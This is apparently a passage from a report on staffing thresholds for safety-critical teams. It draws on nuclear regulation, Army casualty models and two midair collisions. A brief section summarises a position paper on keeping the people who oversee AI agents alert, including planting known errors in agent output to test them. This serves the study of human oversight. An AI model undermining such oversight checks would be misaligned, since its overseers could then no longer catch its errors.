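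The evidence for this feedback is weaker than the arithmetic. Google describes a hypothetical team that had regularly received five incidents per shift for a year, against a limit of two. Its members no longer had time to fix the underlying causes, and some moved to less burdened teams. The example shows what Google's engineers expect to happen. In the essay *Manageable on call for companies without money printers*, a practitioner warns of a "death spiral" in which one or two resignations make a rotation unsustainable and the others start looking for jobs. This is an opinion from experience, and the essay offers no data.

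The NRC has been losing more staff than usual. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress that interns and fellows will replace the agency's most experienced people. He feared that the remaining staff would eventually have more work than they could do. His statement supports the idea that departures increase workload and reduce skill, but he didn't say that the workload was causing more people to leave.

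The Navy findings suggest that crew shortages contribute to fatigue, since sailors named workload as a leading cause of fatigue and GAO linked workload to the shortages. That evidence comes partly from surveys, and it doesn't track whether tired sailors left the service sooner than rested ones.

None of these sources measures how many further resignations one departure causes. An organisation could roughly estimate this from its own records by checking whether people who resigned had worked more overtime than similar colleagues who stayed. But a small team will have too few departures for a reliable figure, and several people may resign for the same outside reason, such as a rival employer raising its pay. Until they have better evidence, planners should treat the 18 places as too few for any team where overtime is already common.

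### Rotating the people who oversee AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents wears down the attention, judgement and skill that the job requires. They propose enforced breaks to prevent long sessions, and rotations that move people between tasks or between doing the same task with and without AI. They also propose dividing long-running or high-stakes oversight into shifts so that each person can rest.

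Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that organisations plant known errors in an agent's output to help decide when an overseer needs a break. If the overseer misses one, the response can be a break, a rotation or retraining. Another warning sign is that a reviewer spends less and less time on each decision while approving as many as before. They acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge people's performance.

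The paper is a position paper that draws on earlier research into automation and human attention. It doesn't test the measures, and it calls on other researchers to evaluate them. It also doesn't specify how long a shift should be, how often people should rotate or how many missed errors should trigger a break, so a team that adopts the measures now would have to find its own numbers.

The proposals would also require a larger roster. If an overseer has to take a break after missing an error, a qualified person must be free to take over at once, and a team with a margin of zero has nobody to send. If each person in a team with three posts also spent four hours a week away from the post, practising the task without AI, each would supply 28 hours a week instead of 32, and the team would need 18 people instead of 16, before allowing for empty places.

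## Allowing for sudden losses and moving people between roles

Even with a full roster, someone may fail to turn up, fall ill at the panel or get hurt in the incident the team is dealing with. Planners can prepare by putting more people on duty than the threshold requires and training people to take over each other's roles.

### Choosing a margin

Suppose each person on a shift has a 90% chance of being available, which means turning up and staying fit until the work is done. The other 10% covers only unexpected losses, because the roster already allows for ordinary leave and turnover. If the threshold is three and only three people are scheduled, the shift succeeds only if all three are available, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%.

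A shift of four succeeds if all four people are available (65.6%) or exactly three are (29.2%), which makes 94.8%. For any number of people, the binomial formula adds up the chances in the same way:

*chance of success = sum of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k from the threshold up to n*

Here n is the number of people on duty, p is the chance that each is available, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. For a plant with a threshold of three and three shifts a day, it gives these results:

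| People on duty | Margin | Success if each person is 90% available | Short shifts a year at 90% | Success if each person is 80% available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 72.9% | 297 | 51.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 94.8% | 57 | 81.9% |
| 5 | 2 | 99.1% | 9 | 94.2% |
| 6 | 3 | 99.9% | 1 | 98.3% |

At 90% availability, the first extra person on each shift prevents about 240 understaffed shifts a year, the second 48 and the third eight. Each extra place takes about five more employees to fill around the clock. Managers therefore have to decide how many understaffed shifts they can accept before choosing how many extra people to schedule.

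They also need a realistic figure for availability. Six people who are each 80% available do worse than five who are each 90% available, so the attendance records are worth checking before paying for a bigger shift.

### What cross-training adds

The table assumes that everyone can do every job. Suppose instead that a shift of five has two monitors and three responders, and the plant needs at least one monitor and two responders. At least one monitor is available 99% of the time, and at least two responders are available 97.2% of the time. Both conditions are met 96.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% if all five people can do both jobs. The plant would have about 41 short shifts a year instead of nine.

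Either team can lose any one person and still cover both jobs, and neither can lose three. They differ only when a shift loses exactly two people. The fully cross-trained team can lose any of the ten possible pairs. The divided team can lose a monitor and a responder (six pairs), but it fails if it loses both monitors (one pair) or two responders (three pairs).

A little cross-training closes the whole gap:

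| Who can do both jobs | Success |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 96.2% |
| One responder | 97.0% |
| One monitor | 98.4% |
| One responder and one monitor | 99.1% |
| Everyone | 99.1% |

Teaching a monitor to respond helps more than teaching a responder to monitor, because it covers three of the failing pairs instead of one. With one person trained in each direction, the team can lose any two people and still cover both roles, and training the other three adds nothing. Cross-training these two does more than hiring a sixth person who can only respond, which would bring the divided team to 98.6%.

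These figures flatter cross-training slightly. They count a cross-trained person as fully competent in both jobs and able to switch instantly.

### Losses with a common cause

The binomial formula is correct only if losses are independent, so that one person's absence doesn't make anyone else's more likely. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a single event removes the whole shift. A fully cross-trained team of five then succeeds 97.2% of the time (0.98 × 99.1%). A sixth person would raise that only to 97.9%, and adding more people to the same shift could never raise it above 98%.

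Several ordinary events could make a team lose several people at once. People who share a control room can catch the same illness. A fire or gas release can injure everyone in one building, and snow can close the only road to it. A crew may resign together over a new contract. If people on other shifts resign too, the planner cannot call them in to help.

A shared cause of absence can make short shifts much more common without removing everyone. Suppose each person is 95% available on nine days out of ten, but only 45% available on the tenth because an illness is going round. Average availability is still 90%, so the problem would be visible only in day-by-day attendance records. But a team of five that needs at least three people has enough only 94.0% of the time, which makes short shifts seven times as common as the formula predicts.

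An incident may both create work and reduce the number of people available to do it. A gas leak needs two responders and may also injure them, so the team is most likely to lose people when it has the most work. A planner who multiplies the chance of an incident by the chance of an understaffed shift will underestimate how often the two coincide.

When a common cause removes a whole shift, only people it doesn't affect can take over. If a second site could take over nine times in ten when the first shift was lost, the team's success rate would rise from 97.2% to 99.0%. The second site must not depend on the same road, power supply or employment contract as the first.

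### The Army's method for reassigning survivors

The problem was harder for the US Army, because its units have dozens of skills and can lose many people at once. In the late 1970s, the contractor Science Applications developed Analysis of Military Organizational Effectiveness (AMORE), a computer method that calculates which jobs a unit's survivors can fill and how soon. Many earlier combat models simply removed a unit once it had lost a fixed share of its people, such as 30%. A fixed limit, like the seven or eight soldiers below which a rifle squad supposedly breaks, doesn't account for who is missing.

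The method has six steps, as described by Ross and Robinson (1982), in *Analysis of Military Organizational Effectiveness (AMORE) User's Handbook*:

1. Analysts divide the unit's work into mission-essential teams. Each team adds one increment of capability and includes only the people it cannot work without. A gun crew might have six members, of whom four are essential.
2. Analysts draw up a transfer matrix, a table with a row for each skill and a column for each role. Each cell gives the minutes someone with that skill needs to reach an acceptable standard in that role. A dash means that the person can't do the job or that the commander wouldn't allow the move.
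3. The computer removes people at random. It draws a number for each person and compares it with that person's chance of becoming a casualty.
4. The computer works out the largest number of teams that the survivors can fill, then finds the quickest way to fill them.
5. It records the share of teams that are complete at various times after the losses.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5, typically at least 25 times, and averages the results.

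Survivors carry on with their own jobs without waiting for orders. Anyone who changes role also has to wait for the commander to assess the losses and decide who goes where, so the analysts add this decision time to the time in the matrix. The computer treats equipment the same way as people, and the unit's capability is the lower of the two results.

Step 4 is a standard piece of mathematics called an assignment problem. Negrelli (1984), in *An Analysis of the AMORE Methodology*, a master's thesis by an Army captain, sets it out like this:

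*minimise the sum of cᵢⱼ × xᵢⱼ*

*subject to: people taken from skill i ≤ survivors with skill i, and people placed in role j ≥ people needed in role j*

Here xᵢⱼ is the number of people with skill i who go into role j, and cᵢⱼ is the time each of them takes to get started.

Minimising the total time doesn't always restore the team soonest. If people can change roles simultaneously, two ten-minute moves finish after ten minutes but add up to 20. The formula would therefore select a single 15-minute move, which finishes five minutes later. A planner with a tight deadline should minimise the longest delay instead.

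### A five-person version by hand

The same steps work on paper for a small team. The plant needs one monitor and two responders, and has five people on duty:

| Person | Usual role | Minutes to take over monitoring | Minutes to take over responding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Monitor | 0 | 10 |
| Ben | Monitor | 0 | 20 |
| Carla | Responder | – | 0 |
| Dan | Responder | – | 0 |
| Ed | Responder | – | 0 |

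Suppose two people drop out just as a pipe starts to leak, and the team takes two minutes to decide who should move. That leaves three people in every case, exactly the threshold.

| People lost | Possible pairs | Best reassignment | Time until both functions work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor and one responder | 6 | Nobody changes role | None |
| Two responders | 3 | Asha becomes a responder and Ben monitors | 12 minutes |
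| Both monitors | 1 | None | Never |

If the team loses two responders, it could also keep Asha at the panel and send Ben, but that would take 22 minutes. Until Asha is ready, the team can either monitor or intervene, but not both.

If the team loses both monitors, Carla, Dan and Ed are still fit, and one of them is free because the leak needs only two people. The team still meets its threshold by headcount, but none of the three can read the panel.

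All ten possible pairs of losses are equally likely, so after losing two people the team has a 60% chance of covering both monitoring and intervention immediately, and a 90% chance from minute 12. The chance never reaches 100% unless a responder learns to monitor. If Carla could take over the panel in 15 minutes, the team would recover from the loss of both monitors after 17 minutes.

That may be too late. If both functions have to be working within 15 minutes, Carla needs to cut her time to 13 minutes. If they have to be working within 10 minutes, Asha is also too slow, and cross-training doesn't help a team that loses people as the incident begins. It still helps when someone misses the shift, because the others can change roles before an incident begins.

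### Results from two Army units

Negrelli tested AMORE on an artillery battery with 129 people, 35 skills and eight howitzers. Each essential team centered on one howitzer and its ten-person section. The first team also included people to direct fire, run communications and supply ammunition, and later teams added commanders. No team included cooks or supply staff. The transfer matrix ruled out letting a cook replace the battery commander. It also ruled out using the first sergeant as an ordinary member of a gun crew, although he could have done the job.

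Each person had a 20% chance of becoming a casualty. At that rate, a section of ten has only about an 11% chance of losing nobody, so the battery depended heavily on substitutions. On average over 50 runs, the battery recovered about half of its capability within 15 minutes and 74.7% within 45 minutes. It levelled off at around 78% after an hour.

Negrelli then changed the inputs to see which ones mattered:

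| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Halving, doubling or tripling the time people took to change roles | Recovery was faster or slower, but reached the same level |
| Raising the commander's decision time from zero to 60 minutes in steps | Recovery got slower with each step |
| Raising each person's chance of becoming a casualty from 10% to 70% in steps | The battery recovered less of its capability with each step |
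| Requiring one more or one fewer junior crew member per team | Both the speed of recovery and the final level changed |
| Dividing the same battery into 16 or 24 teams instead of eight | The speed of recovery changed, and the final level seemed to change too |

The last result is awkward because all three ways of dividing the battery were reasonable. Negrelli concluded that how the teams were defined affected the results more than any other input. He advised using AMORE to compare possible designs for a unit, but not to predict how well a particular unit would perform.

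In one simulation run, a 60-minute delay in decisions appeared to increase the battery's final capability. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it arose because changing the delay also changed the random numbers that determined who became a casualty. Anyone comparing two staffing plans by simulation can avoid this problem by testing both against the same list of losses.

The main example in the handbook is a mechanised infantry company of 166 people, about 120 of whom had a place in one of its 18 essential teams. Most people had a 13% to 18% chance of becoming a casualty. In all 50 runs, the survivors could still fill every team, and on average they had done so within 45 minutes. Equipment limited the company's recovery, and it had recovered 46.6% of its capability after an hour and 70.3% after six hours. Over the six hours, it could have done only 57.9% of the work of an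 undamaged company.

Ross and Robinson also describe a "choke analysis", which finds what prevents a unit from forming one more team. The computer adds imaginary people or equipment, with such a large time penalty that it uses them only where nothing else will do. In seven runs, the infantry company had enough equipment for 15 teams. To form a sixteenth, it needed one more anti-tank weapon in six runs and one more machine gun in the other, so extra soldiers would have made no difference.

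### When more cross-training won't help

Cross-training is useful only if the team has people to spare. In a hypothetical example from the handbook, a unit of 100 people loses 20, leaving 80, exactly enough for 13 teams. If the unit can form all 13, everyone has a job, and only more people or fewer casualties would increase its capability. Ross and Robinson call such a unit "population limited".

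If the same survivors can form only 11 teams, which need 68 people, 12 people are fit but have nothing to do. The unit is skill limited, because a twelfth team would have at least one role that none of those 12 can fill. Ross and Robinson suggest training people from an overstaffed skill to fill the gap, protecting the people who have the scarce skill, or replacing some surplus posts with posts for that skill.

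Ross and Robinson regard a population-limited unit as the ideal because it wastes nobody. To test for this, a planner can work out how many people the unit should be able to lose based on headcount alone, then check whether it can still fill every role after slightly fewer losses. The 100-person unit in the example needs 68 people for 11 teams, so it should still be able to form them after losing 32. Ross and Robinson would test it with about 30 losses.

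They also recommend running the model with no losses first. If a full-strength unit can't fill all its teams, either the data or the unit's design is wrong.

### What AMORE leaves out

AMORE measures whether people are available and assumes that everyone available does the job acceptably. It therefore ignores morale and teamwork. Three survivors from three different crews count as a complete team even if they have never worked together and have just seen colleagues die. This could be a serious omission for a team that must monitor and intervene at the same time, because each person relies on what the others tell them.

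To allow for people changing roles, Ross and Robinson estimated that an artillery battery would take 5% longer to fire if the head of the crew replaced the gunner, and 30% longer if an ammunition handler did. With 30% casualties, the average delay was only 2.4%, because in most cases the gunner survived or somebody nearly as good took over. They judged this too small to matter, but a plant left with its least suitable substitute has to cope with the full delay that person causes, not the average.

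*Military Organizational Effectiveness/Readiness and Sustainability* (Ross, Robinson and colleagues, 1979) had earlier applied the method to tank, infantry and artillery battalions, and estimated how many soldiers would become ineffective through acute reactions to combat. A planner could likewise count people too shaken to work as further losses, although this wouldn't capture how much worse those who keep working perform.

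Like the binomial formula, AMORE draws each casualty separately, so it does not account for losses that happen together. One shell that kills a whole gun crew does more harm to a unit than the same number of casualties scattered across it. To allow for this, a planner can remove everyone in one room or vehicle and check whether the remaining people can fill the roles.

AMORE treats every essential team as an equal share of capability. This may be reasonable for a battery with eight howitzers, because six working howitzers are worth roughly three-quarters as much as eight. But a plant with two of its three posts filled doesn't have two-thirds of its capability if the empty post is its only monitor. For such a team, a planner should calculate how often monitoring and intervention are both working, and how long the gap lasts when they aren't.

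## Deciding when the team is too weak and what to stop doing

People on a weakened team are usually too busy to notice that they can no longer both monitor and intervene. Planners therefore decide in advance when the team will give up part of its work. The trigger can be a percentage of strength lost, such as 30%, or the loss of a named function, such as having nobody who can read the panel.

### Why percentages work badly for small teams

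Suppose a plant needs one monitor and two responders, nobody can do both jobs, and the team must declare itself too weak once it has lost 30% of its people.

| Team | People lost | Share lost | Under the 30% rule | Can it still monitor and intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, three responders | One responder | 25% | Carries on | Yes |
| One monitor, three responders | The monitor | 25% | Carries on | No |
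| Two monitors, four responders | One of each | 33% | Too weak | Yes |
| Two monitors, four responders | Both monitors | 33% | Too weak | No |

The rule gives the wrong answer in the second and third cases. A different percentage wouldn't help, because each team can lose the same share of its people and still be able to monitor and intervene, or be left able to do only one.

A percentage is still useful to someone who has to compare many units and knows only their headcounts. Army commanders are roughly in that position, and the rule comes from armies.

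### The history of the percentage rule

Wainstein (1986), in *The Relationship of Battle Damage to Unit Combat Performance*, looked for the historical basis of the rule. Military analysts commonly put a unit's breaking point at losses of 25%, 30% or a third of its strength, but other estimates varied widely. According to a Canadian study, losing a third of a force would wreck it psychologically, but only "if the experience is repeated". Analysts believed the Soviet army expected a battalion to lose 70% of its strength before being relieved.

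According to Wainstein, two earlier studies had cast doubt on the rule. In 1954, Dorothy Clark of the Operations Research Office, which did research for the US Army, studied 44 American infantry battalions in seven Second World War engagements. She called the idea of a fixed breaking point "a gross oversimplification not supported by combat data". Casualties alone could not explain how much the battalions differed in their ability to carry out a mission.

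Clark listed eleven other factors that might matter. She believed the most frequent and powerful were failures of leadership, of communications, and of fire support and reinforcement. These are closer to lost functions than to lost headcount, so her explanation gives some support to a trigger based on functions.

In 1966, Robert Best of the Research Analysis Corporation examined units from battalions to army groups in the Second World War and Korea. He concluded that casualties could decide the outcome, affect it in proportion or make no difference. He also questioned whether casualties slowed attacks. A slow attack keeps soldiers under fire longer, so the delay may cause the casualties instead. Workplace records can mislead in the same way, because a long, difficult incident may injure more people and also end badly for other reasons.

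### Wainstein's 54 battles

Wainstein reviewed battles from the First World War to the Falklands War of 1982 and found 54 actions with data on both losses and results. A formation collapsed, surrendered, failed in its attack, reached a stalemate or had to leave the line in only 11 of these. Those 11 formations had lost from almost nobody to 56% of their strength, and the one with the heaviest losses was still advancing when another unit relieved it. The other formations kept attacking or defending despite losses that ranged from heavy to appalling. He concluded that there was "no abrupt line" between effective and ineffective units.

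Wainstein could use only battles with suitable records, and he looked for units that had suffered heavy losses, along with some that collapsed after light ones. His 54 actions are therefore not a random sample, so they don't show that about one damaged unit in five fails. He called his review impressionistic and examined no single action in depth. He also made a small counting error, dividing the 43 formations that continued into 11 defending and 33 attacking, which add up to 44.

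Despite these weaknesses, the evidence still counts against the percentage rule, which claims that units break at 30% losses. Even a biased sample can provide counterexamples, and this one includes units that fought on after losing far more than 30% and others that gave up after losing hardly anyone.

Part of the explanation is that losses don't fall evenly. At Antietam in 1862, the two armies lost 34% and 30% of their men in a day, and neither was crippled, because nearly all their soldiers were fighting troops. By the 1980s, fewer than 30% of American soldiers had combat jobs. If a unit of 100 has 30 fighters and loses 15 of them, it has lost only 15% of its people but half its fighting strength.

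### Whether functional thresholds survive

Wainstein's evidence is much less damaging to functional thresholds, because he asked whether units kept fighting. He would not call a formation ineffective as long as some of its men fought on as an organised group. By that test, a rifle squad too small to cover and move at once is still effective, and so is a two-person plant team that can watch a leak but can't isolate it. Some of his 43 formations may have given up one of their jobs, and his test would not have shown it.

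His units were also far larger, ranging from battalions to armies. A battalion of 700 that loses half its men still has 350 to reorganise. But if a plant needs one person at the panel and two at a valve, a team of two can't cover both places, however determined they are.

But units sometimes recover functions that a planner would have assumed were lost. In March 1915, the Second Scottish Rifles attacked at Neuve Chapelle with 700 men and lost 469 in a day. In less than 90 minutes, all but two of the officers were dead or badly wounded, along with 30 of the 50 non-commissioned officers. Private soldiers took over as leaders, and the attack continued.

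A functional threshold is therefore the point past which a team can no longer work as planned. Some teams will improvise beyond it, but planners can't know in advance which ones, so the threshold is more useful as a signal to change what the team is doing than as a prediction that it will collapse.

### What morale means for a small team

According to Wainstein, losing people, equipment, supplies, command or morale could put a unit out of action, and morale was the most important of these. It explained why some units kept fighting after terrible losses while others gave up early. A team can therefore fail while it still has enough people, so meeting the staffing threshold is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the team will both monitor and intervene.

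Losing a member may be especially hard on a small team. Research on Second World War infantry found that casualties in a soldier's own squad damaged his sense of safety more than casualties elsewhere, because they threatened the group he relied on for protection. In a team of three, every loss is within the group its members rely on, so the two people left may be shaken as well as short-handed.

Replacements restore a team's headcount right away, but they need time to learn to work with the rest of the team. Wainstein suggested that a unit that had lost 30% of its soldiers but remained effective might become less effective if it quickly replaced them with inexperienced ones. A plant can reduce this problem by using the same few stand-ins each time and letting them train with the crew.

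Lack of sleep can disable a team without any casualties. In a British Army exercise in 1976, troops who slept three hours a night stayed effective for at least nine days, those who slept an hour and a half lasted five days, and those who didn't sleep lasted three. These figures are no guide to safe hours in a control room.

People in the middle of an action can also misjudge how difficult it is. In an earlier study of 90 infantry attacks in 1944, Wainstein compared units' descriptions of enemy resistance with their casualties. One American division reported "light" resistance in an action where it had 137 casualties, while another reported "heavy" resistance and had 38. Casualties are an imperfect measure of resistance, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely only on a team's own sense of how well it is coping. Two mid-air collisions show what can happen when the decision to get help depends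 on that sense.

### Überlingen, 2002

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The air traffic control centre in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, describes how the centre came to have only one controller at work.

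The night roster had two controllers and two assistants, who weren't authorised to control traffic. When traffic was light, one controller usually went to rest until early morning, and managers had known about this for years. The roster used to have three controllers, so two could work while the third took a break. Staff shortages cut it to two, but the long breaks continued.

That night, technicians were also reorganising the centre's computer systems:

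| Approximate time before the collision | What changed |
|---|---|
| 35 minutes | The supervisor finished his shift, and the controllers took over some of his duties |
| 20 minutes | The radar went into a back-up mode without the visual warning that two aircraft were getting too close |
| 20 minutes | The second controller went to rest |
| 12 minutes | Technicians switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres |
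| 10 minutes | One of the two assistants went to rest |
| Last 5 minutes | The controller gave most of his attention to a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen |

The controller was now doing both radar jobs (planning and directing traffic) and some of the supervisor's work. The Airbus needed a second workstation with its own screen and radio frequency, so he had to move between two positions. A faulty back-up telephone system kept him from reaching Friedrichshafen and took up more of his time.

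The minimum number of people needed had risen while the number at work had fallen. This shortfall would not show in the ratio of aircraft to controllers, which would look safe because the controller had only three aircraft. The BFU later recommended having at least two controllers on active duty at all times, plus extra people to cover breaks. It also recommended a third controller when the centre handled the Friedrichshafen approach, unless another Zurich unit took over that approach. By that standard, a single controller was one or two short.

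The Boeing and the Tupolev were approaching each other at the same altitude. The controller noticed too late to keep them the required distance apart, and 43 seconds before the collision told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's collision-avoidance systems told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended.

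After seeing the Tupolev begin its descent, the controller turned back to the Airbus, which had called him twice. He missed the Boeing crew's message that they were descending too. Nobody in the control room heard an audible alert 32 seconds before the collision. The controller had intervened and then stopped monitoring the result, but the BFU doubted he could have worked out a better instruction in the time left.

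The BFU listed two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advice of their collision-avoidance system. It also listed three systemic causes. Managers didn't ensure that controllers continuously staffed every open workstation at night, they tolerated the practice of leaving one controller alone, and the international rules on collision-avoidance systems were incomplete and partly contradictory.

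The BFU did not say how much each cause contributed. It thought at least one more controller should have been working, but it also found that the missing visual alert would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, leaving ample time to act. The late instruction would also have prevented the collision if the collision-avoidance systems hadn't reacted. Understaffing was therefore a major cause, but the collision would not have happened without several other failures.

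### Washington, 2025

The Washington tower had enough people, but one controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters. The NTSB's full report on the accident Homendy described to Congress, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), explains why nobody separated the two positions.

The tower's procedures set hours when the helicopter position should normally have its own controller, but the supervisor could combine it with another position or split the two at his discretion. They were already combined when he came on duty, and investigators couldn't find out why, because in June 2024 the tower had stopped requiring staff to record a reason.

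The controller began to feel overwhelmed about 10 to 15 minutes before the collision and considered asking for a separate helicopter controller. Then one helicopter left and the traffic seemed manageable again. He told investigators he would have asked if he had received two more. The tower had no guidance on when a controller should ask for relief.

The supervisor later said there had been no need to split the positions because there was only one helicopter at a time. The traffic records show five helicopters on the frequency 90 seconds before the collision. If the positions had been split, one controller would have handled those five helicopters and another the seven aeroplanes.

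The controller warned the helicopter crew about the airliner but never warned the airliner's crew about the helicopter. He intended to, but was busy with other aircraft. When the conflict alert sounded, he should have told both crews where the other aircraft was and how to avoid it. The NTSB noted that his brief call telling the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner took less mental effort than a full safety alert. The helicopter crew didn't hear the words "pass behind" because one of them briefly pressed a transmit switch while the controller was speaking.

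The NTSB thought the tower should have separated the positions. It said this might have given the helicopter crew a better and earlier warning, but did not say it would have prevented the accident. It named both the workload and the lack of any process for assessing risk during a shift as causes.

Its list of causes starts instead with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and failed to act on warnings about it. The system relied on the helicopter crew to see and avoid the airliner, and they failed to do so. They were flying above the route's maximum altitude, partly because the Army hadn't ensured that pilots understood the errors in their altimeters.

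A percentage trigger would have missed the problem in Washington, since the tower hadn't lost any staff that evening. In both towers, getting help depended on someone noticing that the workload was too high. A more reliable trigger uses facts that another person can check, such as the number of open positions without their own controller, a failed warning system or how long someone has been at a post.

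### What a team can stop doing

A team below its threshold has five main choices, and it may need more than one of them:

| Choice | When it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shed load | Some of the work can wait | Each extra task looks too small to refuse |
| Put the system in a safe state | The remaining people can do it | The team waits until it has too few people |
| Call in help | Help can take over in time | Nobody wants to disturb a colleague |
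| Hand over to another team | That team can see and control the system | It lacks the authority or a working connection |
| Drop monitoring or intervening | Nothing else is fast enough | The team slips into it without deciding |

Dropping or delaying work is usually the easiest response to reverse. The NTSB concluded that the assistant controller in Washington should have watched the traffic and put off her notes about helicopters until it was quieter. Controllers could also tell helicopters to wait at set points along the river, and often did so when aeroplanes were using the runway involved in the accident, though no procedure required it.

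In Zurich, the controller at first refused to let technicians switch off the telephone system because he needed it. He gave in a few minutes later, after the departing system manager assured him that it would be back in about 15 minutes and that a back-up was available. Postponing the work would have kept his phone lines open. Banning optional maintenance while a team is short-handed would spare a busy operator that argument.

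A safe state is one the system can stay in without causing harm while fewer people look after it. A chemical plant may be able to shut down, but aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so a control centre has to limit the traffic coming in and deal with what is already there. Shutting down can also be demanding. If it takes two people, the example plant can still do it after falling from three to two. If it takes three, the plant has to start while it still has three, so its trigger must be higher.

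Help is useful only if the team asks for it. The second Zurich controller was resting in the same building, out of earshot but reachable by phone. The BFU thought his colleague would probably have had to overcome a psychological barrier to interrupt his rest. The controller on duty also didn't think he needed help. Three other staff members were in the control room because of the technical work, but he didn't know what their tasks were. Planners can reduce this hesitation by making the call automatic when the trigger is reached and by telling everyone on the shift who the stand-in is.

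The neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe shows why a handover needs preparation. Its warning system detected the conflict about two minutes before the collision. Controllers there tried to phone Zurich eleven times but couldn't get through. They could have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate with the responsible controller before acting outside their own area. Investigators couldn't tell whether either crew was listening to that frequency.

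Karlsruhe could monitor the danger but had no authority to intervene. A team that relies on a neighbour as its backup should agree in advance when the neighbour may act without permission, and give the neighbour a way to reach the system that doesn't depend on the weakened team.

### When to keep monitoring and when to keep intervening

If none of the other choices is fast enough, the team has to stop either monitoring or intervening for a while. Monitoring is usually the better one to keep if the problem is developing slowly, the remaining people can't complete the intervention, or several other things could go wrong. The monitor can still warn people nearby and guide helpers when they arrive.

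Intervening makes more sense when the team knows what is wrong, can finish the job with the people it has, and can't wait for help to arrive. The team also needs to know that nothing else is likely to get out of control while nobody is watching.

Suppose the example plant has a leak and only two people. Isolating the leak takes both of them 20 minutes, and the damage becomes unrecoverable at minute 28. They must start by minute 8:

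*latest start = time when the damage becomes unrecoverable − time needed to intervene*

If a third qualified person can be in place by minute 8, one of the two should keep watching the panel while the other prepares the tools. Once the third person arrives, the team can monitor and intervene at the same time. If help will take longer, waiting until minute 8 gains nothing, so both should go to the leak as soon as they have diagnosed it and told someone outside that the panel is unattended.

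That leaves the panel empty for at least 20 minutes. If another fault could become unrecoverable within ten minutes, the team could stop the leak and still lose the plant to that fault. In that case, it should carry out an emergency shutdown if it can, or move people out of danger. Planners should do this calculation beforehand, because a team with eight minutes to decide will probably not have time to do it properly.

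The choice can also change during an incident. Once the team has isolated the leak, one person should return to the panel before anyone starts less urgent repairs. Someone needs to check that the intervention worked, a step the Zurich controller missed.

### Writing the rule down

US nuclear plants have had a legal minimum number of licensed operators on each shift since January 1984. According to the NRC's *Task HF1*, the regulator set out to base the minimum on models of staffing needs, analyses of operators' jobs and tasks, and studies of accident risk. It also surveyed practice at American and foreign plants. The rule is in 10 CFR 50.54, and the NRC assigned inspectors based at the plants to check compliance. This kind of minimum is closer to a functional trigger than to a percentage, because it counts people licensed for a particular job.

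Operators can fall ill halfway through a shift, so a written staffing minimum needs to cover unexpected absences, including how long the remaining operators may continue short-handed before they have to change what they are doing.

Zurich had written rules for working with one controller, but only during the day. The supervisor had to check the traffic often, and the controller had to be able to get help in time from the supervisor or from a colleague in another sector. Neighbouring sectors couldn't both run with one controller at the same time. The night shift had no such procedure, even though the supervisor had gone home and the only colleague who could help was resting. The BFU found that the night's conditions did not meet the daytime rules.

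Even the daytime rule was disputed. After two incidents in which aircraft came too close while one controller was working alone, Swiss investigators and the Swiss regulator expressed concern about the practice. The centre replied that it was common elsewhere, but nobody assessed the risk objectively.

For the example plant, a rule might look like this:

1. The trigger is having fewer than three fit people, or nobody who can read the panel, or fewer than two who can respond to a leak.
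2. Anyone on the shift can declare that the team has reached the trigger, and doesn't need the shift leader's agreement.
3. The team immediately stops maintenance and deliveries and calls a named stand-in.
4. If the stand-in hasn't taken over within one hour, the team starts to shut the plant down.
5. Normal work resumes only after the stand-in has had a briefing and taken over the post.

The one-hour limit is an illustration, but planners can estimate the effect of such a limit. With four people scheduled and each 90% available, the plant has about 57 short shifts a year. If each stays short for all eight hours, the plant is below its threshold for 456 hours, or 5.2% of the year. If a stand-in always arrives within an hour, that falls to 57 hours, or 0.65%. The team would then be about one-eighth as likely to be short-handed when an incident occurs at a random time.

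The real benefit would be smaller if incidents caused some of the absences, as when a leak injures a responder. The time limit for covering an absence also has to suit the danger. An hour may be reasonable on a quiet night, but it is far too long once a leak has started and the team has eight minutes to act.

Each use of the rule should leave a short record of when the team reached the trigger, what it stopped doing and when it returned to normal. The NTSB similarly recommended that the FAA require air traffic control supervisors to document why they combine another position with the one that handles take-offs and landings. If the same post keeps appearing in the records, the plant needs a larger roster or a different division of work.

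## Testing the number before relying on it

The rule for the example plant sets the threshold at three people, which planners have so far only worked out on paper. To test it, they can stage the worst credible scenario with exactly three people on duty and check whether the team both monitors and intervenes to the required standard. Then they can repeat the scenario with two.

The smaller run is necessary because a pass with three people doesn't show that two would fail. The accounts of the 1961 squad trials leave a similar question open. If two people also pass, either the threshold is too high or the test is too easy. If team members have different skills, planners should repeat the smaller run with a different person missing each time.

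### Scoring missed signals

Assessors should write down a pass mark for each function before the first run. The mark for intervening might be isolating the leak by minute 28, when the damage becomes irreversible. Monitoring is harder to score because a team can abandon the panel without consequence if the leak is the only thing that goes wrong in the drill. Assessors can plant other signals, such as a slow rise in pressure in a distant tank, and count how many the team reports in time. They should also count false reports, because otherwise a monitor who reports everything would get full marks.

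Suppose assessors plant six signals, the team has to report each one within two minutes, and the runs go like this:

| Team | Leak isolated | Signals reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | Minute 25 | 6 of 6 | Passes |
| Two people, both at the leak | Minute 25 | 1 of 6 | Fails on monitoring |
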